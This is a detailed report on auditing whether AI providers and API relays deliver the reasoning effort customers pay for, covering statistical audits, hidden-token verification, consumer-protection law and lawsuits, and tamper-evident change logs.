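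The best fraction depends on how much better the paid level is, which the auditor doesn't know. SWAP therefore spreads the first unit evenly over every fraction from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the evidence is

∫₀¹ (1 + *f*)ʷ (1 − *f*)ˡ d*f*

With no losses, this equals (2ʷ⁺¹ − 1)/(*w* + 1):

| Straight wins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
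| Evidence | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 18.1 | 31.9 |

The audit passes the relay when the evidence reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a cheating relay has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check the evidence after every pair and stop as soon as it is sufficient. Doing this in an ordinary A/B test would inflate the error rate. Six straight wins give 127/7, or 18.1, which is not enough to pass. A seventh raises the evidence to 255/8, or 31.9, and the relay passes. If the seventh pair is a loss instead, the evidence drops to 4.4, and the relay then needs four more wins in a row.

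A real audit fits this calculation. On November 11, Claude Sonnet 5 passed after 26 pairs on a channel that forwarded requests unchanged. It solved every puzzle at the paid effort level and 19 of 26 (73%) at low effort. This gave 19 ties and seven wins, and the audit ended at the seventh win.

Two other results don't fit the published rule. Zhang and colleagues list Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as certified after six pairs on each of two relays, which is impossible under the even spread of bets they describe. The six is probably not a misprint. Each request to the model contained three problems, so six pairs would give scores in multiples of one eighteenth, and the reported scores (0.94 and 0.06 on one relay, 1.00 and 0.11 on the other) all match such multiples after rounding. Perhaps the software weighted the bets differently for these audits. The practical effect is small, since stopping at 18.1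 still limits false passes to 5.5%.

### How well SWAP worked

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 27 models from 11 companies and could certify 20 of them. The shortest audits consistent with the stated rule took seven pairs, or 14 requests. Certifying a model cost between $0.001 (Hy4 Flash) and $3.70 (Claude Opus 5.5), and 13 of the 20 cost $0.20 or less.

The researchers also built their own relay, which forwarded some requests honestly and lowered the effort on others. All the honest services passed, as did 3.7% of the downgraded ones. The researchers don't say how many audits that percentage is based on, and one false pass in 27 would produce it, so the mathematical limit of 5% is better evidence than the measured rate. They also delayed some downgraded answers to imitate longer thinking. For Gemini 3 Flash, honest answers took 34.1 seconds, downgraded ones 7.6 and delayed ones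 31.6. A customer who checked only response times would have accepted the delayed answers, but SWAP certified none of the delayed services.

The seven models that SWAP could not certify include some of the strongest. GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest puzzles in every family at low effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same result at low and high effort in 29 of 30 pairs. Claude Fable 5.2's results differed on only one puzzle, which required arranging nine letters under more than ten rules. The model failed at low effort after about 11,000 tokens of reasoning and succeeded at high effort after about 22,000. An audit with such puzzles would cost more than $10, which Zhang and colleagues consider too much for an ordinary user, though a company with a large AI bill could easily afford it.

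They also argue that customers lose little from a downgrade of these models, since low effort solves nearly everything the program can score. This holds for short puzzles, but it is weak reassurance for someone who uses the model on long software projects, where effort also affects how many files the model reads and whether it runs the tests.

### Six relays that failed an audit

Zhang and colleagues then ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays, which they call A to G. The relays passed 69 audits, and the researchers labeled nine of the failures downgrades and the other eleven upgrades. Relay A passed all 20 of its audits, while the other six relays each failed at least one. But Relay A's scores and waiting times for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are identical to those listed for the researchers' honest channel, so Relay A may be that channel.

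Some of the evidence that relays failed to deliver the requested effort is convincing. On relay C, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.07 at the paid level and 0.05 at low, with answers arriving in under two seconds at both settings. On the honest channel, the paid level scored 0.94 and took about nine seconds. On relay B, Hy4 should have solved none of the puzzles with reasoning turned off, but it solved all of them with reasoning supposedly off and took 18 to 22 seconds at both settings. A customer paying by the token would pay for the extra reasoning. At one relay that raised the effort, a low-effort request cost about five times as much as at a relay that ran it correctly.

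Five of the nine downgrades are much weaker evidence. They all involve GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which still solved many of the puzzles, and in three of the five, the paid answers took longer than on the honest channel. OpenAI may have changed something, or the puzzles may be poorly suited to these models. Nearly identical scores also received opposite labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.90 and 0.70 on relay F, which counted as a downgrade, and 0.90 and 0.72 on relay B, which counted as an upgrade.

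The researchers choose the label by comparing the average of both scores with a midpoint measured earlier on the honest channel. They estimate in advance how many pairs an honest service should need, and give up after three times that number or 20 pairs, whichever is more. A failure and its label therefore depend on an outside reference, although a pass does not. An honest relay can fail if the difference between levels has shrunk since the researchers measured it.

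A dishonest relay could also try to detect the audit. Two copies of the same Nim puzzle, sent moments apart at different effort levels, look unlike most customers' requests, so the relay could deliver the requested effort on those and lower it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. An auditor could make detection harder by disguising the puzzles as ordinary tasks and sending the two copies from different accounts.

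### Checking the number of hidden tokens

SWAP doesn't reveal whether the customer paid for more thinking than the model did. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this, but needs the provider's help on every audit. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn the tokens and blocks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It combines these lists into a hash tree, which produces one short code for the whole set, and gives that code to the auditor. The auditor then asks for a few random entries and checks that they fit the code, which shows that the provider didn't add or alter them afterwards. Small neural networks also check whether each sampled block is related to the answer, because a provider could fill the tree with irrelevant text.

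CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts when the provider had added three false tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were false. One of its networks also rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning wanders. If CoIn wrongly flags an honest provider, the provider has to show the customer the reasoning it wanted to keep hidden.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, PALACE, that needs less cooperation from the provider. It trains a small model to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the question and the visible answer. The provider doesn't take part in individual audits, but it first has to release a set of examples that include the full reasoning. The estimates are rough. The best versions came within 33% of the true number for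 64% of mathematics problems and 65% of coding problems. PALACE might expose a provider that doubles its reported token counts, but it would struggle to detect one that inflates them by a fifth.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider can satisfy both methods, because they rely on evidence the provider supplies. Both methods also differ from SWAP in that they check whether the token count is correct. If a service runs a high-effort request at low effort and truthfully bills for the few tokens it used, both methods should accept the count. A trustworthy count would still help, because a customer who recorded it over time could notice a drop in average thinking.

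*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stronger form of cooperation, a system called TokenProv in which the relay and the provider both sign a record of each request as it passes between them. Protected hardware or a cryptographic proof then ties the billed tokens, including hidden reasoning, to the actual run. The signed records alone added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. If they included the effort level, a relay could no longer change it unnoticed, but the provider could still change how much reasoning that level delivers.

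### A provider that lowers every level would pass

Zhang and colleagues designed SWAP to audit relays, and a pass shows only that the paid level beats a lower one on the same day. Suppose OpenAI moved every effort level of GPT-5.6-sol down one step, so that "high" ran at the old medium and "low" ran without reasoning. The scores that Sun and colleagues measured suggest what an auditor would see:

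| Benchmark | | "High" | "Low" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Before | 99.7% | 96.7% | 3.0 |
| | After | 97.7% | 55.3% | 42.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | Before | 85.4% | 76.4% | 9.0 |
| | After | 76.4% | 66.3% | 10.1 |

A customer who paid for high effort would lose nine points on Terminal-Bench. But the gap between the effort levels would grow on both benchmarks, so the worse service would pass the audit sooner. Claude Code users reported a remapped effort scale in August 2026. If "low" moved down along with "high", SWAP could not have shown whether those users were getting less thinking.

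A change to the default would also pass the audit, because the auditor specifies both effort levels in the requests. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default to medium in March 2026, users who requested high effort still got it.

An auditor could adapt SWAP to test a default. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, leaving the effort field blank on Claude Sonnet 5.5 is exactly the same as setting it to "high". The auditor would send each puzzle once with the field blank and once with "high". If "high" won often enough to reach 20, the auditor would conclude that the blank setting doesn't match the documentation, with at most a 5% chance of a false accusation. To test the default in a product such as Claude Code, the auditor would have to run the puzzles in the product itself and leave the setting untouched.

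Moon's comparison of the two settings on the older Claude Sonnet 5 came close to this test. Explicit high effort cost about one cent (15%) more per call, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2 cents. The difference may be real or an accident of the 30 problems used. Moon also queued the explicit request first in every pair. Choosing the order by coin toss, as in SWAP, would have ruled it out as an explanation.

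### Why dated reference scores are hard to use

An auditor needs last month's scores to check whether "high" effort still means what it did then. When a model comes out, the provider or an independent group could run a large set of puzzles at every effort level and publish the scores and average token counts, so that anyone could repeat the measurement later. Each model would need its own record, since Anthropic calibrates each model's levels separately and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The dated bundle of terms that Moon describes would be a good template.

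An auditor can afford to run enough puzzles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% at the high effort level, an auditor needs about 140 puzzles on each date. These would cost less than a dollar each time at the prices Zhang and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 5. Thirty problems are too few. Moon's accuracy of 92.7% has an interval from 83% to 100%, so a later score of 85% would not establish a decline.

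Scores change even on an honest channel, which is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates in October and November 2026 with the same kind of puzzle and the same settings. The difference between its high-effort and low-effort scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Low-effort scores varied most, from 0.71 to 0.87, but high-effort scores also varied, from 0.89 to 0.97. An auditor who compared a relay's scores with the October figures could blame the relay for a change that happened at Google.

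Some of this movement may be chance. Two of the four dates were consecutive days, and the difference for Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.20 to 0.27 between them. The 0.27 figure comes from 26 pairs, so the low-effort score alone has a margin of error of about 17 points. SWAP also stops as soon as the paid level has won often enough, which tends to exaggerate the difference. This makes SWAP a poor way to measure a score that others will rely on, though it works well for deciding whether a relay passes.

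A better reference would set the number of puzzles in advance, at several hundred, and repeat them on several days after a model's release to measure how much scores normally vary. Later audits would also need repeating. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, with fresh official answers each time, seven gained or lost a flag for unusual behavior.

If the movement Zhang and colleagues reported is real, its effect on customers matters more than the trouble it causes for relay audits. Customers who ran Gemini 3 Flash at low effort would have received noticeably better or worse answers depending on the week, under the same model name and setting. Finding the cause would require Google's records, because an outside test can't distinguish a deliberate change in effort from a change in the servers or the weights.

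## What the law requires providers to disclose

A company's duty to tell customers that it has made a paid AI product less capable is clearest in the European Union, where consumer law sets conditions for changing a digital service after purchase. US consumer law mostly targets companies that mislead customers, so the duty there depends largely on what the company promised. Newer AI laws in California, New York and the EU deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and rarely apply when a product gets slightly worse at ordinary work.

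### When a company may change a digital service in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* covers contracts in which companies supply digital content or services to consumers. Member states have applied it through their own laws since January 2022. Article 19 sets conditions for changes to a continuing service that go beyond what is necessary to keep it up to the legal standard. The table applies these conditions to Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to lower Claude Code's default effort from high to medium.

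| Condition | When it applies | The lower default |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason | Always | Depends on the contract's wording |
| The change costs the consumer nothing extra | Always | Met |
| The company informs the consumer clearly | Always | Probably met by the dialog |
| The company gives reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep | If the harm is more than minor | Not met by a dialog on the day |
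| The consumer can leave free of charge within 30 days | If the harm is more than minor and the consumer can't keep the old service | Mostly avoided, because users could switch back |

The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of valid reasons for a change, including a new technical environment, an increase in users and other important operational needs. A provider short of chips could probably rely on these. But the contract has to state the reason, so a clause that lets the company change anything at any time should not be enough.

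The directive requires clear notice even when the harm is minor. Anthropic did not announce the word limits or the pruning of old reasoning when it introduced them in Claude Code, so on a literal reading both changes violated this requirement for European consumers. Anthropic could reply that a line in a system prompt is too small to count as a modification of the service. The directive doesn't define the term, and *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), a legal article on these rules, treats its meaning as an open question. Article 19 also doesn't require the company to state how much worse the service became, so Anthropic's March notice could satisfy it without the test results, although separate EU rules against misleading omissions might require more.

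If the harm is more than minor, the company also has to explain in advance what will change and when, and that the consumer may end the contract or keep the old version. It must do this on a "durable medium", meaning something the consumer can store and read later, such as an email but not a dialog that disappears after one click.

The directive gives no figure for what counts as minor. Its recitals call for an objective judgment based on the service's purpose and the qualities normal for services of its type. A fall from 60% to 57% of coding tasks completed might well be minor by that standard, even if a few people lost days of work. The objective test favors the company here because it gives little weight to one customer's unusually hard tasks.

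### A default the user can reverse

Consumers have no right to end the contract if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the legal standard. Most Claude Code users could return to high effort with one command, so they would probably have had no right to end their contracts under Article 19, even if the harm was more than minor. Anthropic would still seem to owe them advance notice, because the article expressly lists keeping the old service as an option such a notice may offer.

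This exception suits customers who know what they want but does much less for everyone else, since most users stayed on the new default. It also would not cover the Pro subscribers who used Cowork or the desktop version and could not change the level.

The right to leave adds little to a monthly subscriber's ordinary right to cancel, but it matters more to someone who has paid in advance. A subscriber who prepaid a year at $17 a month and left after two months would get back about $170.

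The pruning bug falls under a different part of the directive because Anthropic did not intend it. A service has to match its description in the contract and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect from a service of its type. If it doesn't, consumers can ask the company to fix it and, if that fails, to reduce the price. For a continuing service, the company has to prove that the service met the standard during the contract. This helps customers who can't afford to run the hundreds of test tasks needed to prove a small loss in performance. But the customer still has to notice a problem, and nobody has settled what level of performance is normal for an AI coding tool.

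The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which is its largest gap. A programmer who buys Claude Code for work has to rely on the contract, unless national law extends the protection.

The United Kingdom left the EU before these rules took effect. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a company modify digital content if the contract allows it and the content still meets the Act's standards of quality, fitness and description. The Act has no direct equivalent of Article 19's combination of advance notice and a right to leave. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let the UK's competition authority decide, without going to court, that a company misled consumers, including by omitting important information. The authority can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

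### How AT&T slowed "unlimited" data

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

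The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used both standards against the mobile carrier AT&T. From 2011, AT&T slowed the connections of customers on "unlimited" plans once they had used as little as two gigabytes in a billing period. The slowdowns made web browsing and video difficult or nearly impossible. When the agency sued in 2014, the practice had affected more than 3.5 million customers. Ad Law Access' *FTC Claims that AT&T Failed to Deliver on ‘Unlimited’ Data Promises* (2014) reports more than 25 million slowdowns, or about seven per affected customer.

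eWeek's *FCC, FTC Sue AT&T for Throttling Data Speeds for Millions of Customers* describes the two counts in the complaint. The deception count concerned AT&T's failure to tell customers properly about the slowdowns. The unfairness count concerned changing their plans while they were still under contract. Customers who tried to leave had to pay termination fees that typically came to hundreds of dollars, according to the FTC. The agency did not object to slowing as such, and explained at the time that the FTC considers the practice illegal only when a company does it deceptively or unfairly.

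AT&T argued that the FTC had no authority over it, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2018. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million, about $17 for each affected customer. It also had to disclose any important restriction next to a claim about the speed or amount of data. The FTC explains in its advice to businesses that a hyperlink or pop-up would not be enough.

An AI company that promised a fixed level of service and then quietly reduced it would be in much the same position as AT&T. A lower default effort is usually harder to challenge, because a phrase like "our most capable model" promises almost nothing about how long the model thinks, whereas "unlimited" is a plain promise. Users who know about the change can also avoid the harm more easily than AT&T's customers, who faced a fee for leaving. A monthly AI subscriber can cancel, and a Claude Code user could restore the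 old setting. Shorter waits would also count in the company's favor.

The FTC would now find it harder to win refunds in such a case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its main route into federal court to recover money for consumers. The FTC can still seek an order to stop the practice, and it can pursue refunds through slower procedures.

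### The updates that slowed older iPhones

In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update that made phones with worn batteries less likely to shut down without warning, partly by limiting the processor's speed. Apple did not clearly tell users about the slowdown. In December 2017 the maker of a popular speed test published results showing that many older phones had slowed down. Apple acknowledged the practice within days, apologized and cut the price of a new battery from $79 to $29. A later update let users see their battery's condition and turn the slowdown off.

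Authorities in three countries then acted:

| Authority | Date | Sum | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's competition authority | October 2018 | €10 million | Apple pushed users to install updates that impaired their phones, without adequate information or an easy way back |
| France's consumer protection authority | February 2020 | €25 million | Apple failed to tell users that the updates could slow their phones |
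| 33 US states and the District of Columbia | November 2020 | $113 million | Apple concealed the battery problem and the slowdown |

Half of the Italian fine was for not giving customers basic information about how batteries age and how to look after them. In France, Apple agreed to pay and to publish a notice on its website. In the American settlement, it admitted no wrongdoing but promised to provide clear information about how it manages battery performance. It also settled a consumer class action for at least $310 million.

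The changes to Claude Code resemble the Apple cases more than the AT&T case. Apple changed software that people already relied on, and the change had a real benefit, just as less thinking gives faster answers. The French case shows that a company can break the law by not disclosing such a tradeoff, even when it has a legitimate technical reason for making it. By the same logic, Anthropic's unannounced word limits seem more open to legal challenge than its lower default, which it announced on the first day.

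But Apple's customers had bought their phones outright, and many of them could have concluded that they needed a new one. An AI subscriber rents a service and expects it to change. Speed is also much easier to measure than the quality of an answer. Anyone can repeat a speed test on the same phone in minutes and get nearly the same result, whereas a model's score on 50 coding tasks varies widely by chance. A court would therefore find it easier to establish that a phone had slowed than that a model had become three points worse on such a test.

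### Subscribers go to court

Several groups of American subscribers have sued AI companies since June 2026. The case that is furthest along, *Kahn v. Anthropic*, is about how much use a plan allows, not how good the answers are, but it shows how a court reads an AI company's promises.

Anthropic sold its two Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) describes how Karl Kahn moved up from Pro to the first Max plan in January 2026 and to the second in April. The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, but the weekly limits did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated these weekly figures for one model, Sonnet 4:

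| Plan | Monthly price | Advertised usage | Weekly usage, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1 | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 | 6 |

On these figures, someone on the $200 plan who used the whole weekly allowance paid about two-thirds more per unit of use than someone on Pro. Kahn found that one fully used session could consume 15% of the weekly allowance, so seven would exhaust it.

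Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports the company's defense that the plaintiffs had ignored what its promises stated. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on November 6, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found the advertising plausibly misleading. Subscribers pay by the month, so a reasonable subscriber could take "20x more usage" to mean 20 times as much per month. Anthropic had explained the session limit on its website, but Tse objected that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages, as quoted in Constantin's *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (2026). The FTC had taken a similar view of AT&T's hyperlinks.

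The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation can go ahead, but Anthropic has not lost the case, because at this stage the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Tse dismissed several other claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. He dismissed Kahn's claim under a California consumer law because Kahn had not given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes. Like the European directive, that law may leave out many of the programmers most affected by a weaker coding tool.

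Constantin also reports that Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods. That may be a bad sign for Isabelo Pascual's lawsuit, which comes closest to the events of March and April. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), the complaint covers people who subscribed directly between March 4 and May 6. It alleges that Anthropic kept charging the full price while faults weakened Claude Code's reasoning and used up allowances faster, and while a new rule made usage during weekday peak hours count for more. Anthropic reset limits, and in May it raised them and dropped the peak-hour rule, but Pascual objects that nobody got a refund for the earlier period.

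A subscriber on the $200 plan paid about $410 over those nine weeks. To recover part of that, Pascual will probably have to identify a promise about quality that Anthropic broke, then estimate how much less the service was worth. Kahn can compare an advertised number with the actual one, but no such number exists for how well Claude Code was supposed to reason. Anthropic's postmortem is strong evidence that something went wrong, but it includes only one measured loss, the 3% from the word limits, which lasted four days.

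A lawsuit that two users filed in June 2026 over the search company Perplexity's $20-a-month Pro plan is closer to model substitution. Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026) reports their allegations that the company sharply reduced access to its Deep Research feature and sent queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. A month earlier, Android Authority's *Perplexity Pro users claim usage limits have been drastically cut* (2026) reported complaints that limits on advanced models fell without notice, while ordinary models seemed unaffected. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, adds that the alleged cuts came partway through fixed-term subscriptions. If the plaintiffs prove this, the comparison with AT&T becomes much stronger, because customers who have paid for a fixed term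 cannot stop paying when the service gets worse.

These are all private lawsuits, but an Australian regulator has brought a related case. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, which had added an AI assistant to its office software subscriptions and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft hid the option to keep a cheaper plan without the assistant, leading about 2.7 million customers to think they had to accept the new plan or cancel. Microsoft later apologized and offered refunds. The case was about price, but the same reasoning would apply to a company that lowered a default setting and hid the option to restore it.

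### What frontier AI laws ask companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. These are risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

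SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a new report. A company could reasonably base its criteria on risk, and then a lower default effort would never qualify. Even if it did, the report would not have to include the product's scores on ordinary coding tasks before and after the change, so the company could comply fully without telling customers how much performance they had lost.

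New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California. A coding assistant that loses track of its earlier reasoning does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The EU's AI Act comes somewhat closer to covering ordinary performance. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including the results of evaluations, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to update their documentation for new versions, keep old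 documentation for ten years after the model's release, and normally answer requests from companies building on the model within 14 days.

A provider that compressed a model's weights enough to reduce its abilities might therefore have to update the documentation. But only regulators and business customers are entitled to that documentation, not subscribers. The duty also concerns the model, so it probably didn't cover Anthropic's three changes in March and April 2026, which were in the product layer. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but a general coding assistant isn't normally high-risk.

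These laws are more likely to apply when a company makes a model more capable. The EU code requires signatories to update their risk reports when a change materially undermines their earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Its examples of changes that might do this include further training, new tools and more computation when answering. A new effort level above the existing maximum could qualify if it let the model complete a cyberattack it could not complete before.

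Raising only the default would usually matter much less, because an attacker could already have chosen the higher level. Safety regulators care about the most a model can do, but ordinary customers mostly use the default setting. A company can therefore lower the default and make the product worse for most users without changing anything these laws were written to control.

### Should there be a specific duty?

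The best argument for a specific duty to disclose is that the company often knows about the loss of intelligence, as Anthropic did in March 2026, and its customers cannot measure it. General consumer law also works slowly. AT&T began slowing connections in 2011 and agreed to refunds in 2019. An AI company would replace its models many times in that period. A specific rule could protect professional users as well as consumers. It would also help companies that disclose these losses, which now risk looking worse than rivals that say nothing.

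Opponents can reasonably answer that a legal threshold for disclosure would be hard to apply. Suppose the law required companies to disclose any fall of one percentage point or more in the share of tasks completed. If a tenth of tasks change result between versions, a company would need to test about 7,840 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall. Running both versions once on each task, at $1.24 a run, would cost about $19,400. A large provider could pay that for a major change but not sensibly for every prompt edit, and a small company might not be able to afford it at all. A threshold would also give companies a reason to test less, since they could not disclose a loss they had not measured.

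A law written around today's settings could also become outdated quickly, since features like ChatGPT's router can be added and removed within months. Requiring a fixed period of advance notice for every change could do harm, because companies sometimes have to act fast, for example to block a new kind of misuse.

These objections are strong against a duty triggered by measured losses, but weaker if the type of change triggers it. A law could require large providers to keep a public log of changes that reduce default thinking, shorten the context the model retains, limit the length of its answers or send requests to a smaller or compressed model. Providers would log each change on the day it takes effect and include any test results they have, or state that they ran no tests. This would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing. The law could require advance notice only for changes that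 customers can't reverse, with an exception for urgent safety measures.

Companies would still argue about borderline cases, and some entries would describe harmless changes, but a log takes little effort to keep and doesn't interrupt anyone. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to log all three of its decisions in March and April 2026. Users who saw the model forgetting things would then have had a change to suspect, although the log would not have revealed the bug in the pruning code.

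## How regulators and auditors could inspect changes

Outside tests can show that a service changed, but only the company's own records show what it changed, when and why. An auditor with access to those records could compare them with the company's public notices and count the changes the notices left out. No current law or agreement clearly requires this comparison for ordinary product changes, though several new ones will send auditors or inspectors into the largest AI companies.

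### From the company's records to its notices

The auditor first obtains every configuration the company ran during the period. This means the weights, serving settings (such as compression and routing), system prompts, defaults and experiments, with the dates each one ran and the users who received it. The auditor should export these from the systems that control them, because a list that staff compile for the audit can be incomplete.

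The auditor can check the record for gaps by drawing 300 random requests from the server logs and asking the company to reconstruct the configuration behind each one from the record. If the company can do this for all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that the record omits the configurations behind no more than about 1% of requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a sample of 300 would have had a 91% chance of including at least one misrouted request, provided the logs recorded which server had answered. This check would probably miss a very small experiment, so the auditor also needs the experiment platform's own list of experiments.

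The auditor would next match each change to a public notice that covers the same change, users and date. OpenAI's note of February 4, 2026 would match its January cut in ChatGPT's thinking time, but the auditor would record the note as 25 days late.

For changes without a notice, the auditor rebuilds the old and new versions and reruns the company's original evaluations to check whether it recorded the results honestly. The auditor then runs a broader suite that includes tasks testing the changed part of the product. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code show why both steps are useful. The change passed the company's tests before release but failed a broader set afterwards. An auditor who reproduced both results would conclude that Anthropic had tested too narrowly, not that it had hidden a known loss. This is possible only if the company has kept its old weights, software and test tasks,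 so it has to know about the audit in advance.

Finally, the auditor interviews staff, because test scores don't show who had doubts about a change. Some of OpenAI's experts, for example, had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. The auditor can ask engineers separately how they decided which changes to announce, whether anyone objected, and whether saving computation was a reason for a change, then compare their answers with messages from the time.

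### An audit of 400 changes

Suppose a company made 400 changes in a year. Its staff flagged 30 as affecting capability, and the company announced 24 of those. By its own count, it disclosed 80% of the changes that affected capability.

| Group | Changes | What the auditor tests | Changes found to affect capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and announced | 24 | The notices, for date, users and content | 24, by the company's own account |
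| Flagged, not announced | 6 | All six | 6 |
| Not flagged | 370 | A random sample of 60 | 3 |

The six unannounced changes disprove any claim that the company disclosed everything, but how many more it left out depends on the 370 changes that nobody flagged.

The auditor tests each sampled change on 870 shared tasks, enough to detect a three-point loss 80% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 60 harmless changes would produce about three alarms by chance, so the auditor retests every change that raises an alarm, using new tasks. In this example, six changes raise an alarm on the first test, and three of those raise one again on the retest.

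Three out of 60 is 5%, which suggests that 18 or 19 of the 370 unflagged changes affected capability. The company would then have announced 24 of about 49 such changes, or roughly half. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the number of unflagged changes that affected capability runs from 5 to 48. The share disclosed could therefore be from 31% to 69%, and even the top of that range is well below the 80% the company would report.

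The true share may be lower still, because a loss of exactly three points for users has only a 64% chance of raising an alarm in both tests, and smaller losses are easier to miss. The auditor also can't conclude from these figures that anyone hid anything on purpose. The staff may have misjudged the three changes in good faith, and the interviews and original test results are the best evidence of whether they did.

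### When the company decides what to flag

An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic announced the changes it flagged could have given Claude Code a score of 100% for March and April 2026. Anthropic might well have flagged only the lower default, which it announced, and not the pruning of old reasoning or the word limits.

Random sampling of unflagged changes corrects for this. It works well when a company is generally careless, but is much less likely to catch one that deliberately hides a single change. A random sample of 60 out of 370 changes has a 16% chance of including any particular change, and a 59% chance of including at least one of five particular changes. A company that expects a 16% chance of being caught may take the risk if the penalty is small.

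The auditor can improve those odds by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. It might test every change to default effort, routing and memory handling, half of the prompt edits and a tenth of the display changes, then weight the results accordingly. It should still test some display changes, since one of them helped to hide Claude Code's pruning bug. The auditor should also test changes made just before users' complaints rose, but report these separately, because changes chosen for being suspicious are not a reliable guide to the rest.

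Rules based on the type of change would give the company less discretion, because an engineer couldn't exempt a cut in the model's thinking by calling it an efficiency improvement. The auditor would then sample changes mainly to find types the rules missed.

### A log the company cannot rewrite

A company that expects an audit could edit its records beforehand. A tamper-evident log guards against this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text or find another text that matches it.

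For each change, the company writes an entry, adds a long random string to it, and immediately publishes the fingerprint of the result. Months later, it shows the entry and string to the auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches. Without the random string, a rival could guess a predictable entry such as "default effort: medium", compute its fingerprint, and check whether it had been published.

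Publishing a fingerprint for every change would reveal how often the company makes them, so it may prefer to combine many entries in a hash tree, like the one Sun and colleagues use in CoIn, and publish only the top fingerprint. CoIn pads the number of entries to the next power of two, so a log of 400 changes would become a tree with 512 places, and nine other fingerprints would prove that an entry belongs to it. The auditor should choose which entries to inspect after the company has published the top fingerprint, so that the company can't alter the chosen entries.

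Auditors can use the log to verify that the company wrote an entry by a certain date and has not altered it since, but not that the entry is true or that the company logged every change. The log takes very little computation, and at five minutes per entry, recording 400 changes a year would take staff about 33 hours.

### Signed labels on answers

A provider can label each answer with the model version, effort level, number of reasoning tokens and a fingerprint of the system prompt, then sign the label with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature should also cover the request and the answer, so that a relay can't copy a label from one answer to another.

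The label proves that the provider made a particular statement about a particular answer, and that no relay altered it. The statement could still be false, but lying is much riskier than saying nothing, because a company that labels medium-effort answers "high" gives thousands of customers signed evidence of the false claim.

Labels are most useful together with a log. If customers save the labels on their answers, an auditor can look up each labelled configuration in the log. Any configuration missing from the log reveals an unrecorded change. The TokenProv experiment showed that signing takes very little computing.

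### What secure hardware can attest

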